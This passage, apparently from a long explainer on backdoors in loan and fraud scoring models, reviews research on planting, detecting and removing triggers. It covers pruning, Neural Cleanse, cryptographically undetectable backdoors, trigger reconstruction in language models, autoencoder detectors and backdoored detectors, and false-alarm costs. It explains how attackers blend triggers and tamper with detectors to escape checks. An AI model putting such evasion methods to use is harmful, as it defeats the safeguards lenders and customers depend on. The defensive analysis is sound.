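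On the forest data, Pleiter and colleagues used fine-pruning to reduce the success rate of a single-feature trigger from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. They had to delete half of the output neurons in the layers they pruned, and the success rate did not begin to fall until they had deleted about 20%. This suggests that the same neurons handled both the trigger and ordinary records. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure its success rate and tell when to stop pruning. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop, because it can measure only the drop in accuracy.

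Tajalli and colleagues instead deleted a fixed 90% of the neurons in the relevant layers. The table gives the attack success rate of the record-dependent trigger after pruning and retraining.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | SAINT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal incomes | 25.4% | 84.3% |
| Bank marketing | 23.3% | 100.0% |
| Forest types | 98.7% | 65.5% |
| Card fraud | 0.2% | 91.5% |
| Particle collisions | 64.0% | 77.7% |

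Pruning greatly weakened the backdoor in three of the ten models. FT-Transformer, which Pleiter and colleagues had largely repaired, kept its backdoor on the forest data and lost about 17 points of accuracy.

Ordinary retraining also has mixed effects. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the population by altering a quarter of the features in a quarter of the training records, then retrained two models from scratch. The attack success rate for TabNet fell to 19% on the income data and 24% on the forest data, but for SAINT it stayed at 99% and 92%. A lender that regularly retrains its model may therefore remove a backdoor by accident, but it cannot rely on this.

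A firm could also compare a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this comparison flagged every backdoor in its tests on language models. But two clean models also slightly exceeded the threshold for flagging, because their training used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. A bank that bought a single scoring model would rarely have clean models from the same training process to compare it with.

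### Searching for the trigger

A backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, so an unusually small change should be enough to move other records into that class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the shortcut as an extra region of the input space that belongs to the chosen class and lies close to the other classes.

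Neural Cleanse is the best-known method that looks for such shortcuts. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, it takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that sends records from all other classes there. It then checks whether one of these changes is much smaller than the rest, using the index

index = |L − m| / (1.4826 × MAD)

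where L is the size of the change for a class, m is the median size over all classes, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from m. An index above 2 indicates a backdoor. The search needs access to the model but not to the training data, which suits a firm that bought its model from a supplier.

This index cannot work for a model with two classes, such as "approve" and "decline". Suppose the smallest changes have sizes 4 and 20. The median is 12, and both sizes are 8 away from it, so the MAD is also 8. Each class then has an index of 8 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 0.67. Any two unequal sizes give the same index, so it never reaches 2.

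Tajalli and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse missed all their backdoors. But four of their five datasets have only two classes, and on these nearly all the scores were between 0.66 and 0.69 for both clean and backdoored models, so those failures are not evidence that the trigger was well hidden. The forest data provide a fairer test because they have seven classes, and Neural Cleanse failed there too. The highest score for a backdoored model was 1.52, while one clean model scored 1.91.

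Pleiter and colleagues mention a newer method by Xiang and colleagues that can handle two classes, but they did not test it. Instead, they set one feature at a time to each possible value and recorded how the predictions changed. This simpler search exposed a trigger in a feature that normally had little influence. When the trigger was in an influential feature, they could not reliably distinguish its effect from normal behaviour, because changing such a feature alters many predictions in a clean model too. In a clean loan model, for instance, setting the loan's credit grade to one particular value put over 90% of records in the same class.

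Changing one feature at a time can also miss a trigger that needs several. The loan data have 68 features, which form 50,116 groups of three. With ten values per feature, a full search would try about 50 million combinations. That might be feasible with a fast model, but many harmless combinations, such as a high income with no debts and a small loan, would also push nearly everyone towards approval.

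### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors unless widely trusted cryptography is broken, so better tests may not fix all of these failures. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. They give separate results for testers who can only submit records and see the output (black-box access) and for testers who can read the whole model (white-box access).

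The black-box result applies to any model, including boosted trees. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of each record is a valid signature and changes its output if it is. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one record on which this model differs from the clean version. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's code.

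The main white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method whose classifier has the form

decision = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. In a backdoored model, the gᵢ are not quite random, because multiplying any of them by a secret change to the record gives almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), this change reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Telling these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers would amount to solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

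The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The training data and procedure can be exactly what the bank specified, so inspecting them would reveal nothing.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software and found no difference from clean models in statistical tests. The practical threat is limited because the backdoor adds small amounts to numerical inputs, and many fields on a loan form accept only categories or round numbers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can find input changes that work even better, so the key gives its owner no extra power over this model.

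*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only networks with a single layer of random weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to any neural network that its supplier has scrambled to hide its workings, but the construction is purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the idea to image classifiers that are already trained.

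Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks with a fixed random first layer, where even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Their backdoor instead makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. None of these white-box results covers boosted trees, which many lenders use.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that do not require finding the backdoor:

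- The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with honest random numbers. This is costly, and it suits a supplier that provides only computing power better than one hired for its expertise.
- The firm could add random noise to each record several times and average the scores. This protects only against triggers that change a record by less than the noise does, and heavy noise makes ordinary scores worse.
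- The firm could continue training the model on its own data. However, the researchers prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

### A backdoor that the defender can reconstruct

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned data. The paper proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides whether a record carries the trigger if the defender can read the model's weights and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some with the trigger and some without.

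The argument starts from the fact that planting such a backdoor is itself a learning task. Let S be the attacker's set of examples, each labelled according to whether it carries the trigger. Let Train be the training procedure, and let B report whether the finished model gives the attacker's output for a record x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a rule for recognising the trigger, and it is as accurate as the backdoor is reliable. Nothing in Train depends on the secret except the labels in S. A defender with an equally large set of examples can therefore run the same procedure and get an equally accurate rule. It also follows that if a trigger rule is too complicated for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it through labels either.

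This is compatible with the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues because their attacker does not use labels to plant the backdoor. The attacker puts the secret into the model through an added signature check or through the random weights, and rerunning an honest training procedure on labelled examples would not reproduce either. Kaneko lists these as separate channels that the theorem does not cover, and it also does not cover training records that an attacker has optimised to carry information about the secret.

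Goldwasser and colleagues' proof concerns whether a tester can detect that a backdoor exists, while Kaneko's concerns whether a defender who already has examples can work out the rule. A backdoor can be impossible to detect and still easy to reconstruct. With random Fourier features, the secret change is the same for every record, so anyone who sees one record before and after the change can subtract the two to get the key.

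Kaneko's experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not tabular scoring models. In one test, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position in a list of 16. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights, both accuracies stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

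Another test is closer to an in-range trigger, because the model had to respond only when several chosen strings of text appeared together. With the true labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker for rules with one to ten strings. Kaneko then replaced those labels with ones obtained by searching the backdoored model for its trigger. The defender did equally well for one or two strings and needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight, but most attempts failed with ten.

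The proof does not depend on the type of model, so it should apply to a poisoned scoring model, but these experiments don't show how well reconstruction works on loan or payment data. A lender's main difficulty would be obtaining examples that carry the trigger. Ordinary records are plentiful, but before the first successful attack the lender may not know of any record that contains it. The first examples might come from a fraud investigation or from a check that stops suspicious records as they arrive.

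## Would a detector on incoming records catch a trigger?

A check on incoming records could stop a triggered application even if nobody at the firm knows that the scoring model has a backdoor. Whether an autoencoder would catch the trigger depends mostly on the values it uses. If they are out of range, a range check already catches them. If they are ordinary, an autoencoder may catch the trigger when the combination breaks a relationship between features and the reference data are clean, but the signal is often weak. No published study appears to have tested an autoencoder on triggers in loan, payment or census records, so the evidence comes from calculations, tests of other detectors and related fields such as malware.

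### Values outside the range, and very small changes

Pleiter and colleagues set their out-of-range triggers 10% of the feature's range above its highest value. If a lender's loan terms run from 12 to 60 months, the trigger would be a term of about 65 months. A range check always catches that, but an autoencoder may not. Suppose terms are spread evenly over the range and the network can only guess the average of 36 months. The squared error, in standardised units, is then 4.3 for the 65-month loan and 3.0 for an ordinary 60-month loan.

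The main trigger in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* was much cruder and set the chosen features to 10 standard deviations above their averages. Even that may not produce a large reconstruction error, since the linear autoencoder for income and credit limit reconstructs (10, 10) perfectly. An autoencoder therefore adds little to a range check against such triggers.

Triggers at the other extreme hardly change the record. In the bank example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger could be in the last digits of the requested amount. If amounts have a standard deviation of €10,000, a €7 change moves the standardised value by 0.0007, far less than the network's ordinary error. Neither a range check nor an autoencoder would detect this change.

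### Does an in-range trigger have to be rare?

An attacker who uses only ordinary values has a reason to choose a combination that honest applicants seldom submit. If 1% of applicants had the combination by chance, a lender with 10,000 applications a month would approve about 100 people a month through the backdoor, regardless of the rest of their records, and the extra defaults might reveal it. If only one applicant in 100,000 has it, the backdoor is triggered by accident about once every ten months, but the combination is then rare enough that an anomaly detector might flag it.

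However, a trigger can be common among good borrowers, because the backdoor changes nothing when it fires on people whom the model would have approved anyway. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) built triggers like this for models that sort computer files into malicious and benign. The method picks a feature value that is common in benign files and strongly suggests a benign file, then repeats the process using only the files that have that value. Hundreds or thousands of real benign files contained the finished trigger, even when it covered 32 features. When the researchers chose each value separately, no real file matched after three or four features.

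Making the trigger blend in weakened the attack. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training files and used only the 17 features that an attacker could realistically change. The blended trigger got 17% of previously detected malware past a boosted-tree model, compared with 41% and 44% for two more conspicuous triggers.

For a lender, a blended trigger might be the combination of owning a home, having ten years in the same job and applying for a car loan. That combination is ordinary by itself but unusual in a record with four recent missed payments. A detector that models the whole record could still detect the mismatch, though the signal would be weaker than for a combination that never occurs.

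Attackers can also copy the relationships that a detector relies on. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) designed triggers for hospital records with 17 measurements over 48 hours. Random noise that ignored how a measurement develops from hour to hour looked unlike real data, and the researchers expected a simple defence to catch it. Noise that followed the measured covariance between hours looked much more like real data, although they judged this by eye. Pleiter and colleagues did something similar when they assumed an attacker who knew about the defence, using the most common values among records that already had the desired outcome.

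If a trigger adjusts existing values instead of replacing them, detection depends on the direction of the change. In the income and limit example, a threshold of 0.33 flags 1% of normal records. Adding 0.5 to the income and subtracting 0.5 from the limit shifts the difference between them by 1, and the detector would flag about 37% of records carrying the trigger. Adding 0.5 to both leaves the difference and the reconstruction error unchanged, so the detector would flag only the usual 1%.

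### New combinations are common

No clean record contained all three of Pleiter and colleagues' trigger values, so a firm could in principle catch such a trigger with a simple rule that flags any record with three values that never occur together in the reference data. However, the rule would also flag many honest records.

Suppose that a record has 30 independent features with 20 equally likely values each, and that the firm has 100,000 clean reference records. Then

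groups of three features in a record = (30 × 29 × 28) / 6 = 4,060

possible combinations of values for each group = 20³ = 8,000

chance that a given combination is missing from the reference data = (1 − 1/8,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−12.5) ≈ 0.0000037

expected number of new combinations in a clean record = 4,060 × 0.0000037 ≈ 0.015

So about 1.5% of honest applicants would have a combination of three values that the firm has never seen. That might be tolerable, but the rate rises steeply with more features or more values per feature. With 68 features, the number in Pleiter and colleagues' loan data, it is about 17%. With 30 features that have 30 values each, every group of three features has 27,000 possible combinations, and the chance that the firm has never seen a given one rises to about 2.5%. The average honest record then contains about 100 new combinations, and practically every record has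 at least one. Real features have some rare values, which produce more new combinations than this calculation assumes.

An autoencoder avoids most of these false alarms because it learns relationships between features rather than storing a list of combinations. If three features are unrelated, it has no relationship to learn, so a new combination of their values gets no higher reconstruction error than a familiar one. For the same reason, it misses a trigger whose combination is missing from the training data only by chance.

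How often this would happen depends on the trigger values. If each of the three values occurred in 5% of the 589,000 loans and the features were unrelated, about 74 loans would contain all three, so finding none would be strong evidence that the trigger breaks a real relationship. If each value occurred in only 1% of the loans, the expected number would be 0.6, and finding none would be weak evidence of that. An attacker would therefore have a better chance of avoiding an autoencoder by combining moderately uncommon values from unrelated features.

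### A few odd features in a long record

Even a trigger that breaks a relationship can get lost in the score, which usually averages the errors over all features. If a trigger adds a squared error of 1 to each of 3 features out of 68, the mean rises by only

(3 × 1) / 68 ≈ 0.044

Whether that increase is enough to detect depends on how well the network rebuilds normal records. If errors on different features are independent and normally distributed, and the average squared error per feature is 0.05, as in the income and limit example, the mean over 68 features has a standard deviation of about 0.009 across records. The trigger raises that mean by five standard deviations, which is easy to detect. If the average squared error is 0.5, under the same assumptions, the standard deviation is 0.086 and the trigger adds only half a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 2% of normal records would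 then catch about 5% of triggered ones. Errors in real records also tend to rise and fall together, because some people's records are hard to rebuild on every feature, and this makes a small increase even harder to detect.

A test on computer logs shows the same effect. For *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) trained Deep SVDD, a detector that measures distance from a central point, on sequences of 40 log entries from a supercomputer. The untampered detector caught 95% of ordinary abnormal sequences. But when the researchers put abnormal entries into otherwise normal sequences, it missed 99.9% of those with one abnormal entry, 64% of those with four and 14% of those with six.

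A detector can measure how the error is distributed across features as well as how large it is. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) scores network traffic by the share of the total error that falls on the features for timing between packets, because the attack alters only that timing.

A trigger is harder to detect when the firm doesn't know which features the attacker will use. In the example with an average squared error of 0.5, the three trigger features would account for about 12% of the total error, compared with 4% in a typical record, which is a clear difference if the firm is watching those three. But in an ordinary record, the three features with the largest errors account for about a quarter of the total, so a search for the most suspicious group of three would usually pick features that have nothing to do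 with the trigger.

### What the outlier tests found

Tajalli and colleagues ran two general outlier detectors, isolation forest and DBSCAN, on training data in which 2% of the records were poisoned with their record-dependent trigger. DBSCAN groups records that have enough close neighbours and treats the rest as outliers. The researchers describe both detectors as failures, but the counts are more informative when compared with what random flagging would have caught.

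| Detector and dataset | Clean records flagged | Poisoned records caught | Expected from random flagging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest, personal incomes | 2.0% | 0 of 520 | 10 |
| Isolation forest, forest types | 2.0% | 0 of 9,296 | 186 |
| DBSCAN, personal incomes | 55.6% | 94 of 520 (18%) | 285 |
| DBSCAN, forest types | 13.8% | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 1,304 |

Isolation forest did worse than chance. It missed all 520 poisoned income records, which would have had a probability of about 1 in 40,000 if it had flagged records at random, so it must have rated them as more ordinary than many clean records. This may be because the trigger pushes many records towards the same values, and isolation forest needs more cuts to separate a record from a dense group. DBSCAN also did worse than chance on the income data, where it flagged more than half of the clean records. On the forest data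 it did better than chance, but only about 3% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

These figures do not establish how well an autoencoder would work on live applications. The detectors screened training data, so the poisoned records helped define what counted as normal. A detector with clean reference data, or one better than isolation forest at finding unusual combinations, might do better.

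The malware study gives more direct evidence that extra features hide a trigger. Isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all 2,351 features. When the researchers kept only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier, it caught all 6,000 poisoned files with the conspicuous triggers, but wrongly removed 11,184 to 15,362 of roughly 300,000 benign files. This worked because the researchers assumed that the attacker would use important features. A lender that tried the same approach would miss a trigger in features it had dropped.

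Isolation forest missed nearly all the blended triggers, even when they used 32 features. With boosted trees, it caught 204 of 6,000 poisoned files (3.4%) and removed about 3% of the benign ones. With a neural network, it caught 2.9% and removed 4.4%. Neither result is meaningfully better than chance. However, the poisoned files were themselves benign and carried a pattern typical of benign files. Malware carrying that pattern would be a more unusual combination, and the study did not test whether a detector could recognise it on arrival.

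The closest thing to a direct test of an autoencoder also involves malware. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) planted a trigger that let one chosen malicious file through while the classifier still caught the rest of its family. As one defence, they trained an autoencoder on clean benign files and looked for high reconstruction error on malware carrying the trigger. They describe this and their other single-file methods as not yet fully developed, and consider a different approach, monitoring activations inside the classifier, the most promising. Defenders have an advantage with malware that they lack with loans, because a malicious file differs from the benign reference data even without a trigger. A loan applicant who would default may look much like one who would repay.

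### When the reference data contain the trigger

Many firms would train the detector on the same records as the scoring model. If an attacker has poisoned those records, the detector learns to treat the trigger as normal.

Suppose that no clean record contains all three trigger values, but that 0.25% contain any given two of them. After training on clean data, a masked-feature model that sees the first two values might give the third a probability of 0.1%, which produces an error of −ln 0.001, or 6.9. Now suppose that poisoned records with all three values make up 2% of the reference data. Among records with the first two values, the share that also have the third is

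2% / (2% + 0.25%) ≈ 89%

The error falls to 0.12, compared with 3.0 for a value that occurs in 5% of records and can't be predicted from the rest of the record. The trigger is now easier to predict than many legitimate entries. If the network learned the frequencies exactly, even 10 poisoned records among 100,000 would lower the error to about 3.3, though a real network might not learn the pattern from so few.

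The danger depends on how the backdoor got in. If a supplier trained the scoring model on its own poisoned data, the lender can train a detector on past applications that the supplier never touched, and those will not contain the trigger. If a broker slipped poisoned records into the lender's own files, the obvious data for training the detector are compromised. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) points out that autoencoders in general need clean training data, which a firm facing a poisoning attack cannot assume it has.

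Poisoning an autoencoder can be hard, though. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment and keep retraining on new readings, so an attacker can try to gradually shift what counts as normal. On a widely used dataset, poisoning failed to hide any of the ten attacks tested. Physical readings follow strict relationships, so this result may not carry over to loan applications.

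### Looking for errors that are too low

Some poisoned records may be recognisable because the network learns them too easily. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Picket*, used this idea to filter corrupted records out of tabular training data. Their network is a masked-feature model that hides one feature at a time. Early in training, the software gives each record the score

score(x) = Σ errorⱼ(x) / median errorⱼ

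where the sum runs over the features and the median is taken over all records. Dividing by the median puts numbers, categories and text on a similar scale. The filter then removes records with unusually high scores, which tend to contain random mistakes, and records with unusually low scores, which tend to be poisoned. Liu and colleagues explain that effective poison is usually concentrated in a few places, so the network fits it quickly. Filtering after training had finished worked less well.

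The filter's AUROC was close to 80% or higher on wine-quality and pulsar data in which 20% of the records were poisoned. On the wine data, poisoning reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, and a version of the filter with thresholds chosen from the distribution of scores brought it back to 75.0%.

The poison in these tests was meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, not to plant a trigger. A backdoor also needs far less than 20% poison. Still, records that share a fixed trigger are concentrated in the same way, and isolation forest's failure on Tajalli and colleagues' data shows that poisoned records can look too normal. A firm that screens its training data should therefore inspect both ends of the score distribution.

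*Picket* has a second stage that checks incoming records with small classifiers, one for each possible output of the scoring model. The classifier receives the record and its error on each feature, and estimates whether corruption has changed the scoring model's output. All the classifiers are trained on artificially corrupted records. Across nine combinations of dataset and scoring model, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 74% to 86%, compared with 66% to 74% for a single summed error.

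Most of that gain came from treating each output separately. A single classifier for all outputs, given the same inputs, beat the summed error in only four of the nine cases. Treating outputs separately may help against triggers. An applicant with several missed payments may look ordinary among all applicants but odd among those the model approves, and a trigger moves such applicants into the approved group. Liu and colleagues did not test this on a backdoor, and a scheme trained on artificial errors might not detect one.

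### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy offers a way to train a detector on data that may already be contaminated. Its original purpose is to prevent a model from revealing whether any particular person was in the training data. A training method M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if

P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models. A small ε means that one record can barely change the result. A poisoned record then has little influence too.

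In practice, the software limits how much each record can contribute to a change in the network's weights, then adds random noise. At each training step it calculates

Σ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise

Here gᵢ is the gradient for record i, which determines how the weights would change to reduce the error on that record, and ‖gᵢ‖ is its size. No record can contribute a gradient larger than C.

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, tried this on an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They mixed images of letters into the training data, then tested whether the network could pick out 1,000 new letters from among 10,000 new digits. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 9% for random guessing.

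| Letters in the training data | Ordinary training | Noise level 5 | Noise level 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 92.1% |
| 0.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 88.2% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 68.1% | 95.4% | 90.3% |

Noise recovered nearly all of the lost performance when contamination was heavy, but slightly reduced performance when there was almost none. Too much noise kept the network from learning properly. A firm would have to choose the noise level without knowing how contaminated its data are.

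Du and colleagues tested a backdoor on a different kind of model, an image classifier. They changed four pixels in the corner of some training images of digits and gave those images the wrong label. With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was 97.1%. Limiting each image's contribution to training, without adding noise, reduced the success rate to 0.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.0% to 97.8%. It also made the poisoned images easier to find, because the classifier no longer learned their false labels and so had a large error on them. The area under the precision-recall curve for detecting them rose from 27.0% to 92.1%.

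That is encouraging for a firm that trains its own scoring model, but it is weak evidence about how autoencoders would perform on incoming records, because the method found poisoned images by their false labels. An autoencoder does not use labels, and a new loan application does not have one yet.

The protection also weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much larger the average error is on an outlier than on normal data. With c outliers in the training data, the bound contains the term e^(cε) − 1. Because they scale all errors between 0 and 1, the bound becomes useless once this term reaches 0.5, which happens when cε is about 0.41. For an ε of 0.01, that is about 40 poisoned records, even before counting the bound's other terms. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Researchers are still working on stronger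 guarantees, as in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

The method has two practical drawbacks. Du and colleagues report that each pass through the training data took up to 80 times as long. The method also cannot distinguish a poisoned record from a legitimate rare one. Du and colleagues cite earlier work showing that differentially private models lose the most accuracy on under-represented groups, and note that their detector exploits the same effect. A lender's detector would learn less about people like the recently arrived surgeon, and would probably flag more of them.

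### When the detector has a backdoor too

Whoever trains an autoencoder can tamper with it. In *BAAAN* (2020), Salem, Sautter and colleagues planted backdoors in image autoencoders. During some training steps, they added a coloured square to the input and trained the network to output an image of their choice instead of the original. On clean images, the mean squared error rose by less than 0.001, so an ordinary test of reconstruction quality would probably miss the backdoor.

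Salem and colleagues mention fraud detection as a possible target but did not test it. Their attack would work badly against an anomaly detector because it makes the output differ from the input, which produces a large reconstruction error. But an attacker could use the same training method to make the network copy any record that carries the trigger. The error would then be small however unusual the rest of the record was.

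Cheng and Yuan achieved this kind of evasion with detectors for computer logs. They assumed that a firm hires a dishonest provider to train its detector and keeps some private data to check the result. The provider takes 50 normal sequences and makes 200 copies of each, replacing up to six entries with other normal ones. The unchanged entries are the trigger. Training on these copies makes the detector ignore the positions that vary, and two extra terms in the loss keep the copies close to the centre of the normal data. The attacker can later put abnormal entries in those positions. The training data contain no anomalies, so inspecting them for anomalies would find nothing.

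The tampered detectors still passed sequences at a high rate when several entries were abnormal. On ordinary anomalies, Deep SVDD's recall barely changed, from 94.4% to 94.2% on one dataset and from 95.4% to 95.6% on the other. The recall of a second type of detector fell from 82.8% to 70.6% on one dataset, a drop the firm's private test might have revealed. *BadSAD* (2024) describes a similar attack on an image anomaly detector, also by someone who controls the training.

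A lender that buys the scoring model and the detector from the same supplier gains little protection against that supplier, who can build the detector to ignore a trigger planted in the model. Training the detector in-house prevents this, as long as the supplier did not also provide the reference data.

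## What do false alarms cost in fraud detection?

Even a detector trained in-house on clean data will flag some genuine customers. In payment fraud, genuine payments outnumber fraudulent ones by hundreds to one, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than detected frauds. The number of false alarms a firm can tolerate determines how strict its threshold must be, and therefore how much fraud the detector can catch.

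### Precision falls when fraud is rare

Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, tested an autoencoder on a public dataset of European card payments. They trained it on genuine payments and chose its threshold using a small sample that included 20 frauds. In the final test, the model caught 73 of 100 frauds and wrongly flagged 7 of 4,900 genuine payments, so 73 of its 80 alarms were correct, a precision of 91%.

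Frauds made up 2% of that test sample, but only 0.172% of the full dataset (492 of 284,807 payments). With the same error rates, the full dataset would give

frauds caught = 0.73 × 492 ≈ 359

false alarms = (7 / 4,900) × 284,315 ≈ 406

precision = 359 / (359 + 406) ≈ 47%

The same sum is quicker in odds:

odds of fraud after an alarm = odds before it × (recall / false positive rate)

For this autoencoder, the ratio in brackets is 0.73 / 0.00143, or about 511. The odds of fraud before an alarm are 1 to 49 in the test sample and 1 to 578 in the full dataset. After an alarm, they are about 10 to 1 in the sample but slightly worse than even in the full dataset.

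The correction is larger for weaker detectors. The table shows it for five of the methods tested. One-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data. Poovendran and colleagues' own similarity method compares the autoencoder's code for a payment with 10,000 stored codes of genuine payments.

| Detector | Frauds caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 4,900) | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.172% fraud |
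|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Similarity to stored codes | 78 | 2 | 98% | 77% |
| Autoencoder error | 73 | 7 | 91% | 47% |
| LOF | 74 | 8 | 90% | 44% |
| One-class SVM | 78 | 29 | 73% | 19% |
| Isolation forest | 52 | 45 | 54% | 9% |

These corrected figures are rough because seven false alarms are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Given sampling error alone, the autoencoder's precision could be anywhere between about 30% and 69%. The researchers also chose the thresholds on a sample with 2% fraud. At the real fraud rate, a stricter threshold would probably be better, though it would catch less fraud as well as raise fewer false alarms.

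### A trigger used once in a million payments

Now suppose that a criminal uses a planted trigger in one payment out of every million, and that the autoencoder is as good at catching triggers as it was at catching card fraud. That is generous, given how weak the signal from an in-range trigger can be. For every million payments,

triggers caught = 0.73

false alarms = 0.00143 × 999,999 ≈ 1,429

precision = 0.73 / 1,429.7 ≈ 0.05%

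Reviewers would have to clear almost 2,000 genuine payments for each trigger they found. Even with perfect recall, they would still face about 1,400 false alarms per trigger.

For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.73 per million, and no test on this dataset could confirm a rate that low. When a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine payments, the usual 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.73 per million would therefore take about 4 million genuine payments with no false alarms, and the dataset has only 284,315 genuine payments.

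### Working within an alert budget

If a payment firm handles a million payments a day and its team can review only 500 alerts, the firm has to set its alert threshold to flag only the 500 most suspicious payments. At a fraud rate of 0.172%, there are about 1,720 frauds a day, so even a perfect detector could send reviewers at most about 29% of the frauds.

AUROC is a poor measure of performance under such a limit because it averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. If the firm can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.2%, a detector that caught no fraud up to that rate and all of it beyond would be useless to the firm, despite an AUROC of 99.8%. Recall at the highest false positive rate the firm can tolerate is a better basis for comparing detectors.

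The system in Bourla's (2026) *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* filters online purchases in several rounds, partly with an autoencoder, then scores the remaining ones with LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. Bourla sets the threshold to target a false positive rate of 0.15%, and the system keeps recalculating it from recent scores to hold the number of false alarms steady as traffic changes. The test set contained 118,108 purchases from the last 20% of the period, after all the training data.

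| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 1,141 | 2,923 |
| Genuine | 190 | 113,854 |

Recall was 28% at a false positive rate of 0.167%. The system raised only 1,331 alarms for 4,064 frauds, so recall could not have exceeded 33%. Precision was 86%, partly because the fraud rate was fairly high, at 3.4%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 23% on the card dataset, where the fraud rate is 0.172%.

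Bourla also tested whether confirmed frauds help catch later ones. Adding a record of devices already linked to confirmed fraud raised the number of organised-ring frauds caught from 157 to 170 out of 300. Overall recall rose to 28.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.170%. The gain was small mainly because confirmation came too late. In a simulation with ten institutions and a one-day delay, 78% of ring transactions happened before any institution had confirmed the ring. Similarly, a lender or payment firm that found one use of a trigger could block later uses, but only if the attacker had not already finished.

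### Where does a weight of 13 come from?

To compare thresholds, Bourla uses the cost function

cost = 13 × false alarms + missed frauds

which treats one false alarm as being as bad as 13 missed frauds. With this weight, an alarm is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 13/14, or 92.9%. The setting described above costs 13 × 190 + 2,923 = 5,393, while flagging nothing at all costs 4,064. A much stricter threshold, which raised 241 alarms and caught 230 frauds, costs 3,977, only 2% less than having no detector.

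Whether the system is worth running therefore depends on the weight given to a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. The looser setting is better than flagging nothing as long as a false alarm counts for less than about six missed frauds.

Bourla credits the weight to the Merchant Risk Council's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024), a survey of 1,166 merchants by a trade association and two Visa businesses. The survey contains no such ratio. A more likely source is Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), a market research paper that estimates US card payments worth $118 billion were wrongly declined in 2014, compared with $9 billion lost to fraud. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 13.1.

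If that is the source, the weight is based on a misreading. The two figures are totals for the whole market, so their ratio depends on how many payments were wrongly declined as well as on what each one cost. Halving the number of wrongful declines would have cut the ratio to about 6.5 without changing the harm done by each one. The merchant also doesn't lose the full value of a declined payment, because it keeps the goods and the customer may pay with another card.

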